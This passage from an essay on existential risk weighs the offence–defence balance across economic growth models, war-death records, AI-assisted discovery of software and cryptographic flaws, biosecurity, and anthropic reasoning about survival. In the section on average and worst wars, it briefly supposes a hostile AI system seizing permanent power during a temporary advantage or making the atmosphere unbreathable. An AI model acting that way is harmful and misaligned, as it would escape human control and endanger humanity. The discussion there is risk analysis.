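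One way automation helps defenders is that attackers and defenders who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer that only the attacker knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for detecting vulnerabilities can also help attackers. Better tools therefore raise both sides' effective investment, and whether this makes software safer depends largely on how close defenders already are to a complete search for flaws.

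### How much a richer society would spend on safety

Garfinkel and Dafoe take each side's investment as given. Economists have asked how much a society would choose to spend on safety as it grew richer, and whether that would be enough. Their models have no separate attacker, and combine accidents, wars and every other man-made danger into one hazard rate. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, wrote it as

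hazard rate = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is the world's total consumption and H is its total output of safety goods, which range from laboratory protection to treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The parameter ε sets how fast danger grows with consumption, and β sets how well safety goods offset it. Aschenbrenner's simulation uses 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β. With these values, the hazard rate rises by about 7 per cent if consumption and safety goods both double. To keep it constant while consumption doubles, the world has to produce about 2.5 times as many safety goods.

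In these models, surviving for ever means that humanity never destroys itself. It has a chance of this only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough for the cumulative risk, which is the hazard added up over all future time, to be finite. Even at a constant 0.1 per cent a year, catastrophe is certain eventually. If the rate starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its value each year, the cumulative risk is only about 0.1, and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent.

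If ε is smaller than β, this happens even if the share of resources spent on safety never changes. If ε is larger, a fixed share leads to certain catastrophe, and survival depends on people shifting resources to safety as they get richer. Whether they would shift them fast enough depends on a third parameter, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before and wellbeing has an upper limit, so rich people gain little by consuming more but would lose a great deal by dying. Aschenbrenner cites studies of investment and labour supply that mostly put γ above 1.

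In Aschenbrenner's model, if ε is too far above β, the danger grows faster than safety technology can, even if nearly everyone works on safety. This is because technology improves in the long run only as fast as a growing population supplies researchers, and a larger population also consumes more. Based on a published range for the productivity of research, this happens once ε exceeds a threshold somewhere between 1.5 and 3 times β.

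Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later paper with the same title, replaced this with a simpler model in which technology grows at a given rate:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

A is now the level of technology, and x is the fraction of potential consumption that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky products. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, as in the paper's simulation. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If people instead keep their old level of consumption and put the whole gain into safety, x halves and so does the hazard rate. Holding consumption steady in this way lowers the hazard rate only when β is greater than α. Otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero, which the paper describes as another way of destroying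 civilisation.

| Parameter range | Fixed share spent on safety | Share chosen to maximise people's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: ε below β | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| Aschenbrenner: ε moderately above β, γ above 1 | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible |
| Aschenbrenner: ε moderately above β, γ at most 1 | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |
| Aschenbrenner: ε far above β | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |
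| Trammell and Aschenbrenner: α below β, γ above 1 | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner: α below β, γ at most 1 | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner: α at least as large as β | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

There is little evidence about which row describes the real world. Aschenbrenner reasoned that technological risk has grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has apparently not fallen. In his formula, this implies that ε is greater than β, but he could not find good data on safety spending. He called the range where nothing helps "surprisingly possible".

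### Faster growth and total risk

Both papers conclude that faster growth can make humanity safer in the long run, even if it makes the near future more dangerous. The reason is clearest when the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technologies with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year before it reaches safety. If this takes 50 years, the chance of getting through is 61 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 25 years and the chance is 78 per cent.

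A faster pace improves the odds of survival only if safety can eventually be reached. If the hazard rate stays at 1 per cent for ever, the chance of surviving for ever is zero at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, in this simple model, a temporary acceleration lowers cumulative risk if that risk is finite and makes no difference if it is infinite. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that safety lies ahead should therefore expect the faster pace to raise humanity's chance of survival from 24 to 31 per cent.

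Aschenbrenner openly assumed that safety can be reached. Before analysing the effects of growth, he set aside the range where catastrophe is certain, partly because he thought it less likely and partly because no intervention could change the outcome there. The second reason may justify planning only for the survivable cases, but it does not justify treating them as more likely.

Acceleration can also do harm in the cases he set aside. A civilisation that stops at a hazard rate of 0.01 per cent a year will last a hundred times longer on average than one that moves on to a permanent rate of 1 per cent. Both are certain to end eventually, so comparing their chances of surviving for ever would miss this difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten civilisation's expected lifetime when γ is below 1.

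When γ is above 1, safety policy strengthens the case for growth in the model. Early on, people are too poor for it to be worth giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later they are rich enough to spend on safety, and the hazard rate falls. This gives an economic reason to expect a time of perils, even if decision-makers care little about the distant future. In the simulation, they discount future wellbeing at 2 per cent a year.

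The simulation starts with a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, which rises to a peak about 25 years from now. In this simulation, humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of never destroying itself, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise this by 0.7 percentage points. Most of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4 per cent of its value each year. Several of the parameter values are illustrative, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast.

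### Objections to the growth models

The argument for speed assumes that danger comes from having a technology, but the danger may come from developing it, as with each draw from Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. If policy stays the same, total risk is unchanged when ζ is 1 and doubles when ζ is 2.

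They reply that policy would respond, and that some safety measures cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories are at work, so the total monitoring bill is lower if several risky experiments run in one year than if they are spread over ten. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and they accept that the overall effect of speed is ambiguous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the newest version of the paper, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", though growth could still be too fast.

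A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argued that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. In the models, stagnation at any positive hazard rate eventually ends in catastrophe, but that could take a long time. Suppose the hazard rate with today's technology is 0.01 per cent a year, and humanity has a 20 per cent chance of getting past the peak to permanent safety. Stagnation then gives a better chance than growth of surviving any period up to about 16,000 years. The case for continued growth depends on how much weight people give to the time after that.

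Safety research can also continue while development slows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risks to advanced AI. The state risk comes from running systems at a given level of capability, and the transition risk comes from each increase in capability. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause removes the transition risk while it lasts, and the state risk falls as researchers learn. A year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

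The benefit of slowing down depends heavily on that rate of learning. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows that if safety researchers learn nothing, moving computing power from capability research to safety research raises total risk, because it only prolongs the exposure. If all the danger comes from increases in capability and safety research does produce knowledge, slowing down never raises the risk and usually lowers it. Gan assumed a rate of learning at which a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, so the model cannot show that a real pause would work that well.

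Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is fatal. In it, safety measures improve with time, whatever happens to technology, and reduce the hazard rate in proportion to the square of the time elapsed. Suppose time is measured in decades and the hazard rate starts at 10 per cent a decade. If technology grows as the square root of time, humanity has an 82 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If it grows as time to the power of 1.5, the hazard rate falls too slowly and catastrophe is certain. Faster growth helps only if safety measures also improve faster.

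Much therefore depends on the assumption that a single planner sets safety policy for the whole world. Real governments and companies compete, and each would suffer only part of the harm from a global catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk from a race to build highly capable AI depends on market structure and institutions as well as the technology. A richer country may value its survival more and still build a dangerous weapon if it fears that a rival will build one first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefit of growth. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. Failures that severe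 and lasting are easy to imagine, so this objection weakens the case for speed more than the choice of parameters does.

The hazard formulas also assume that ε and β, or α and β, stay constant, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's work gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the number of zero days in their software example. When both sides double their effort from one unit to two, the hazard rises by 78 per cent, as it would in Aschenbrenner's formula if ε exceeded β by 0.83. When they double their effort from four units to eight, the hazard falls by a third, as if β exceeded ε by 0.58. An economist who estimated the parameters from the first doubling would conclude that growing investment makes catastrophe certain unless the share spent on defence rises, even though equal investment in this example eventually lets the defender find every flaw. In the missile example,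 the number of hits never starts to fall, because it doubles each time both arsenals double.

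## What does the evidence say about which case holds?

The longest record bearing on the offence–defence balance is of deaths in war. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok uses it to argue that the balance rarely changes much, even when technology does. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of the world's population that died in war each year varied enormously but had almost no long-run trend. The death rate was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft.

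Tabarrok sees similar stability in newer fields. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, giving criminals and terrorists far more computing power, but viruses and ransomware still endanger only a small part of the internet's economic value. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the harm they do. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to show why it would differ from every earlier technological revolution.

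### Why the death rate might stay level

One of Tabarrok's explanations is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore both helps and endangers every attacker, and may leave their relative power about the same.

His other explanation comes from the failed predictions of "peak oil". In the 2000s many writers expected a shortage of oil to bring down industrial civilisation. They projected rising prices but ignored the substitutes that high prices would encourage. If oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can replace each barrel with $150 of vegetable oil pays only $50 more.

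Tabarrok thinks people make the same mistake when they make forecasts about weapons. Accurate rifles let assassins shoot at presidents from half a kilometre away, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. Owners can afford to spend more on protecting more valuable targets, so if $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective defence that cost less than the carriers it would otherwise lose.

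This argument assumes that an effective, affordable defence exists. It also implies that death rates are a poor measure of the balance. Suppose long-range rifles raise the cost of protecting a president from $10 million to $100 million a year, and the government pays. The number of assassinations stays the same, so the death rate doesn't reflect the tenfold increase in cost. Losses on the internet are a poor measure for a similar reason. Businesses put valuable things online only where they can mostly protect them, so if defence were difficult, the internet would be smaller, but losses would still look small beside its total value.

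The main weakness of applying the oil comparison to human survival is that people often adapt only after something has gone wrong. A government can improve its security after an assassination, but nobody can adapt after an attack that kills everyone.

### Average wars and the worst wars

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, accepts that the death rate has no long-run trend but doubts that this is much evidence about the balance. A balance exists between two particular rivals, whereas the global death rate covers all wars. Strong defences can even raise the death rate by making wars last longer, as in the First World War.

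O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, because some theorists expect states to become fewer and larger when offence has the advantage. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land. O'Keefe is almost certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 per cent. This measure makes attackers look more successful. It is also rough, because better transport and administration could have produced larger states too.

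A stable average can also hide short periods in which one side dominates. Many societies have fallen to invaders whose advantage was temporary, and were not restored when the balance returned. O'Keefe argues that a hostile AI system would likewise need only one period of advantage long enough to take power permanently.

Such a system might not be a defender in Tabarrok's sense either. O'Keefe imagines an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable, which would kill most people but do little harm to machines that no longer needed humans to maintain them. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual presents a similar problem, because people willing to die have less reason to protect themselves from their own weapons.

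O'Keefe also points out that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. No conflict in the data killed more than 100 people per 100,000 before 1600, but several did in each later century. No war matched the Thirty Years' War until the two world wars, about 300 years later.

One reader objected that weapons might not explain this trend. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the country's population but barely affected the global death rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. If that explains the trend, wars now involve more countries at the same time but aren't necessarily more destructive for each of them. This weakens the trend as evidence about weapons, but wider wars are still bad news for survival, because a war can end humanity only if its effects reach everyone.

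Tabarrok's flat trend is therefore evidence about average harm. O'Keefe's rising peaks come closer to measuring the worst case, though no war in the data came anywhere near killing everyone.

The lack of biological attacks is weak evidence about whether biology favours offence or defence, because sequencing has been cheap for only a decade or so. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic is 1 per cent if biology is offence-dominant and 0.1 per cent if it is defence-dominant. The chance of ten years without one is then 90 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. Someone who started out thinking the two cases equally likely should lower their probability of offence-dominance only from 50 to 48 per cent.

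### When threats grow faster than defences

Another reply to Tabarrok compares attackers and defenders to predators and prey. When foxes eat too many rabbits, the foxes begin to starve and the rabbits recover, so both populations usually survive. But local extinctions are common in a sealed jar of plants and insects, where the prey has nowhere to hide. Balance in nature depends partly on refuges and partly on changes slow enough for both sides to adapt.

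A delay in defence matters more when attackers' capabilities grow faster. Suppose those capabilities double every T years, and defenders can handle the threats of L years ago. Attackers are ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). If defenders are five years behind, the attackers' lead is about 19 per cent when capabilities double every 20 years, but a factor of 32 when they double every year. If AI speeds up the invention of weapons this much without shortening the defenders' delay, the stability of the past six centuries will be a poor guide to the future.

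### Software flaws in 2026

Software is a good place to look for such a change because AI has already made searching for flaws much faster. Organisations that catalogue security flaws recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, attributes the count to VulnCheck, a security firm, which also says that researchers found most of the flaws with AI's help. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

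If the percentage of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total number of flaws doubles, the number exploited also doubles. At 1.4 per cent, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws, and 1,400 of 100,000. Attackers have had little time to work on the newest flaws, so they may exploit some of those later.

Google's researchers use a much narrower count, which is also rising. They identified 141 flaws that had been both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack users who have not yet installed it. They do not attribute the rise to a flood of zero days.

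This is a problem for Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find eight. In the model, the attacker would have 1.6 usable flaws on average. If the defender has repaired only four of the eight, the attacker would have 4.8.

The flaws AI finds also tend to be serious. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of these flaws allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer from a distance.

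The evidence on attacks themselves is somewhat more reassuring. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed about 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August. That is about 40 per cent more per month than in 2025, but the number of recorded flaws rose faster. Many of the supposed exploits contain no working code, and some are AI-generated fakes. However, public code is weak evidence of what skilled attackers keep to themselves.

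### What "the balance" means in software

Whether these figures favour offence depends on what "balance" means. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. The table applies several of the meanings he discusses.

| Meaning of the balance | Evidence | Which side it favours |
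|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | Estimates of what an attack costs differ by up to a factor of a million | Unclear |
| Damage | Financial losses are large, but military effects have been limited | Mixed |
| Frequency of attack | Google's monthly count of exploited flaws rose by about two-thirds in 2026 | Moving towards offence |
| Coercion | A small country can threaten the many digital targets of an advanced one | Offence |
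| Inconvenience | People juggle dozens of passwords, and some work on isolated networks | Offence |

Two of the arguments that Lohn collects, that attackers need only one success and that they have to get through every layer of defence, seem contradictory but can both be true. Suppose a network has five layers, each of which stops half of the attacks that reach it. An attacker who tries one route has about a 3 per cent chance of getting through. If there are 100 routes and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96 per cent.

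AI strengthens both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI system working on its own found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. An attacker could use the same ability. The report notes that defenders of critical services have to know that a tool is reliable before they use it, while attackers can tolerate mistakes. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) finds the overall balance between harmful and protective uses of AI unclear and contested.

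Almost all of this evidence concerns average harm, but human survival depends more on the security of a few critical systems than on the total number of flaws. A single flaw in a system that controls weapons could be far more dangerous than a thousand extra flaws in office software, which could cost businesses a great deal without putting anyone's life at risk. Lohn thinks cyberattacks are usually less directly disastrous than nuclear war or engineered pathogens, but that they could in principle cause disasters in almost every other field.

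### Weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption is an exception to the stability Tabarrok describes, because the balance shifted towards defence. During the Second World War, governments used teams of codebreakers to read each other's messages, and the outcome was often uncertain. By the early twenty-first century, anyone could download free encryption software that, as far as outsiders knew, no government could break. Such encryption allowed online banking and shopping to grow.

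On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

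The US government's warnings, published three days earlier, were harder to interpret. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but a notice it issued with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

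Cryptographers had already developed "post-quantum" methods to withstand future quantum computers, and the US standards agency had approved several. These methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, but many organisations had not finished switching to them. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the switch to take them several more years, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

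An invented example shows why the delay matters. Suppose a hostile group has a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering the same weaknesses. The chance that it finds them before the switch is complete is 26 per cent if the switch takes six months, and 84 per cent if it takes three years. If the weaknesses affect the methods used to encrypt messages, even a quick switch would not protect messages that an attacker had already recorded and could decrypt later.

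The episode also shows that surviving past attacks is limited evidence that a cipher is secure, because a cipher with an undiscovered weakness has survived them too. Each failed attempt to break a cipher is evidence of its security only to the extent that the people trying could have found a weakness. AI has improved the search for weaknesses, so decades of apparent safety have turned out to be weaker evidence than they seemed.

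This is closer to the worst case than a count of software flaws is, because everyone who uses the same mathematics is exposed at once. It is therefore a shared cause that can make defences fail together. But broken encryption would threaten survival only indirectly, by giving attackers access to something more dangerous or by helping to start a war.

It also mattered who found the weaknesses first. Both companies reported them to the US government and gave defenders time to prepare. Another discoverer might have kept them secret and used them. The companies point out that laboratories outside the US do such research too.

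### Why biology seems to favour attack

In biology, most of the evidence is argument rather than measurement, because nobody can ethically test how well an engineered pandemic would spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that laws and treaties limit research into how much AI helps people make weapons. Researchers often have to study harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and much of the relevant data is classified.

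One study that the report cites does reach a verdict. In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, conclude that biology currently favours attack. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the five asymmetries they identify:

- Pathogens can spread faster than defenders can produce vaccines.
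- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions.
- Attackers can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a modified version, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail repeatedly and try again, while one failure by defenders could be catastrophic.
- Defenders have more money, better equipment and easier access to scientific knowledge, because attackers have to work in secret.

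The first four favour attack. Only the last favours defence, and that advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adds that repairing a living body takes deeper understanding than damaging one. Unlike a weapon, a vaccine also has to be safe.

Counting asymmetries does not show how large they are. The difference in cost, for example, may matter less than it seems. Suppose an attacker spends $500,000 on a pathogen, and a government spends $2.5 billion on reusable masks for 50 million essential workers. The government has spent 5,000 times as much, so the balance favours offence by the usual definition, but a rich country can easily afford the masks. The ratio would matter much more if the government had to spend another $2.5 billion for every new pathogen.

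AI mainly affects the advantage in access. The Safety Report cites a study in which one model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Some experts think novices would still struggle to get materials and carry out the laboratory work. The US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that AI design tools could not yet create a pandemic-capable pathogen from scratch, according to War on the Rocks, but AI has advanced a great deal since. Attackers' access also depends on who shares biological data and tools. Pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies keep much of their data and many of their tools private, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), so openly available data and tools, including those from universities, are the greater concern.

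These findings cover how many people could attack, but not whether a defence would work. Like Righetti's estimates, they also mostly concern epidemics that humanity would survive.

### Defences that work against any pathogen

The arguments about speed and choice assume that defenders develop countermeasures only after a pathogen appears. Air filters, masks and germ-killing lamps can be in place beforehand, and they don't depend on identifying the pathogen. Modifying a virus to evade a vaccine doesn't necessarily help it get through a filter.

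Such defences do not have to be perfect, because an epidemic grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose that number is 3, and that filters and masks each cut transmission by 60 per cent. Together they leave 16 per cent of the original transmission, so each infected person infects only 0.48 others on average and the outbreak dies out. If an attacker infects 1,000 people directly, the total number of infections will be about 1,900. The pathogen can still kill, but it no longer spreads exponentially, which is what made it so much more dangerous than an ordinary weapon.

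Missile defence has no such threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the American Strategic Defense Initiative as an example of how hard it can be to overturn an attacker's advantage. The programme was meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete by intercepting them, but despite heavy investment it failed to produce an impenetrable shield. A missile that gets through does its full damage however many others are stopped, whereas each infection that a filter prevents also prevents the infections that would have followed from it.

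More contagious pathogens require more protection. If each infected person would normally infect 12 others, the same filters and masks would reduce that to an average of 1.9, and the epidemic would continue to grow. A third measure that also cuts transmission by 60 per cent would bring the average to 0.77.

The protection also has to cover the places where people infect each other. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* describes far-UVC lamps, which emit a wavelength of ultraviolet light that can inactivate more than 95 per cent of airborne pathogens in occupied rooms without harming people. Suppose half of all transmission would otherwise happen in rooms with these lamps, and the lamps prevent 95 per cent of it. A pathogen that would have spread from each person to 3 others still spreads to about 1.6. The lamps work in this example, but too few buildings have them, which is much the same problem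 as with cryptography.

RAND has studied how the United States would cope if it had to rely on physical protection because no vaccine was available. One of its three catastrophic scenarios was a pathogen that spreads rapidly from person to person. Masks protect people only if they put them on in time. If a pathogen spread for months without causing symptoms, most people might catch it before they knew of the danger. Filters and lamps that run all the time avoid this problem, and routine genetic sequencing of samples could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen earlier.

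### Epidemics and extinction

A country that fails to stop an epidemic can still prevent extinction by protecting enough people, with enough food, water and power, for society to recover. Stocks of masks and food for essential workers could achieve this even if most other people became infected. So even if biology favours attackers who want to cause a pandemic, it may still favour defenders who want humanity to survive one. The balance depends on the attacker's goal, as it did for the mountainous country in the first section.

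This reasoning is less reassuring for mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural bacteria use. Nobody is known to have made one. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed shape might escape detection. A Hoover Institution report lists mirror bacteria among the novel risks of biotechnology and warns that they would probably evade existing defences.

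Biologists also worry that mirror bacteria could infect animals and plants and persist in soil, because the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. Filters could protect people indoors but not farmland, and stockpiles would eventually run out. If mirror bacteria could spread like this, the defences that make extinction unlikely in an ordinary pandemic might fail, so one such pathogen would matter more for survival than hundreds that defenders could contain.

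Some writers expect defence to gain the advantage eventually. The EA Crux Project points to fast vaccine design, better surveillance and far-UVC light, but warns of a dangerous period before these are widespread. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks that attack has an advantage in biology now but that future technology could conceivably reverse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA as one way to give defenders an advantage.

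Even if they are right, humanity would first have to survive the dangerous period. The evidence that biology favours attack today mostly concerns pandemics rather than extinction, so it is of little help in estimating the hazard rate during that period.

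## Does having survived so far show that defence is winning?

Humanity has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years and has not destroyed itself. Suppose that a forecaster in 1945 thought the world equally likely to be offence-dominant, with a 1 per cent yearly risk of self-destruction, or defence-dominant, with a 0.01 per cent yearly risk. The chance of surviving eighty years is 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent, at the higher risk and 99 per cent at the lower one. Survival should therefore raise the probability that the world is defence-dominant from 50 per cent to 99/(99 + 45), or about 69 per cent. The estimated chance of surviving the next thousand years, averaged over both cases, rises from 45 to 62 per cent.

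The update is modest because the dangerous world also had a fair chance of lasting this long. Even if the safer world were perfectly safe, eighty years of survival would favour it by only about 2.2 to 1. Survival is much stronger evidence against very high hazard rates. The probability of the safer case would rise to 98 per cent if the dangerous case had a rate of 5 per cent a year, but only to 52 per cent if that rate were 0.1 per cent.

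A low hazard rate may also be due to attackers being few and deterrable, as with nuclear missiles, rather than to good defences. Suppose the forecaster thought three cases equally likely: defence-dominance, offence-dominance with few capable attackers, and offence-dominance with many. The first two have a hazard rate of 0.01 per cent a year and the third has a rate of 1 per cent. After eighty years of survival, the probabilities of defence-dominance and of offence-dominance with few attackers have each risen from 33 to 41 per cent. The two offence-dominant cases together are still 59 per cent likely, and the one with few attackers would become dangerous if the weapons became cheap.

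### The anthropic shadow

If humanity had died out in 1970, nobody would be alive today to know it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) give that name to the part of history that nobody could observe because the events in it would have left no observers. They argue that this selection effect makes people who rely on the historical record underestimate the risk of such events.

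Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a volcanic eruption as large as that of Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of one in each million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Over a million years, there is then a 50 per cent chance of no eruption and a 5 per cent chance of an eruption that people survive. Only 5 in 55 of the histories with survivors, or one in eleven, therefore contain an eruption. Survivors who estimated the risk from that frequency would understate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero, so they conclude that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

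By the same reasoning, anyone alive to ask about human extinction in 2026 was bound to find that humanity had survived the previous eighty years, whichever hazard rate is correct. The forecaster should therefore stay at 50 per cent.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who learns all about Earth's history. The Martian would have been there to learn of humanity's extinction had it happened, so the shadow does not affect the Martian's estimate, which should rise to 69 per cent. A human with the same information differs only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian". Neither fact bears on the hazard rate, so the human should also say 69 per cent.

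Counting civilisations gives the same answer. If 1,000 civilisations had an annual hazard rate of 1 per cent and another 1,000 had a rate of 0.01 per cent, about 450 of the first group and 990 of the second would survive eighty years. Only the survivors can ask how safe they were, but 69 per cent of them are in the safer group.

Thomas suggests that the shadow argument is attractive because it resembles a familiar mistake. Someone who catches only big fish in a net with six-inch holes should not conclude that the pond has no small ones. But the size of the holes is normally unrelated to the number of small fish, whereas a high hazard rate makes it less likely that anyone will be alive after eighty years.

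Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5, but not the conclusion. If the true chance of an eruption is 50 per cent per period, survivors will tend to see eruptions in about one period in eleven. But that doesn't mean survivors who see one eruption in eleven periods should believe the chance is 50 per cent. They should compare that possibility with a chance of one in eleven, the rate they observed. Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times more likely if the chance is one in eleven. Given that people survived, a record of exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times more likely if the chance is 50 per cent. Together, these facts favour one in eleven by about 72 to 1. Thomas calls the shadow argument a form of base-rate neglect because it uses only the second fact.

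Thomas's reply depends on the principle that people should match their beliefs to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. Some philosophers dispute this. The alternative is to reason as if one could have been anybody who ever lives. Suppose a world of 10 people and a world of 100 are equally likely. The chance of being any particular person is then one in 10 in the first world and one in 100 in the second, so learning which person one is favours the smaller world by ten to one. Dangerous worlds tend to have fewer people in total, so this "doomsday argument" could outweigh the 2.2 to 1 in favour of safety. The same reasoning would also change the odds of an ordinary coin toss if the result affected the size of the future population. Thomas finds this implication unacceptable, and it is a good reason to keep the simple update.

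### Evidence that the shadow affects less

The same dispute arises over natural disasters, where there is far more data. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were above 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. A less strict test, which rules out rates that would have made survival less than 10 per cent likely, lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000. Applying that test to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

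They then checked whether a selection effect could have misled them. Any species able to study its own past must have survived long enough to develop that ability, so it might find a long history behind it however dangerous its world. But in a very dangerous world, the survivors would mostly be species that developed quickly. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, a surviving species would typically have taken about 1,000 years to reach science, and humanity took far longer. If the ability arises by chance at a steady rate, correcting for selection weakens the limits by less than a factor of two.

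The correction is much larger if the ability always takes a fixed time to develop. If that time were about 200,000 years, people could learn nothing about the extinction rate from a 200,000-year history, according to this method. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible. Signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Thomas thinks the long history would count as evidence even if the timetable were fixed, because a species that survived the 200,000 years it needed is more likely to live in a safe world.

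Under this method, the forecaster has a further reason to count the years since 1945. Even with a fixed timetable, the method discounts only the time before a species can study its own past. People could already do that in 1945, so all eighty years count, and the probability of the safer case still rises to 69 per cent.

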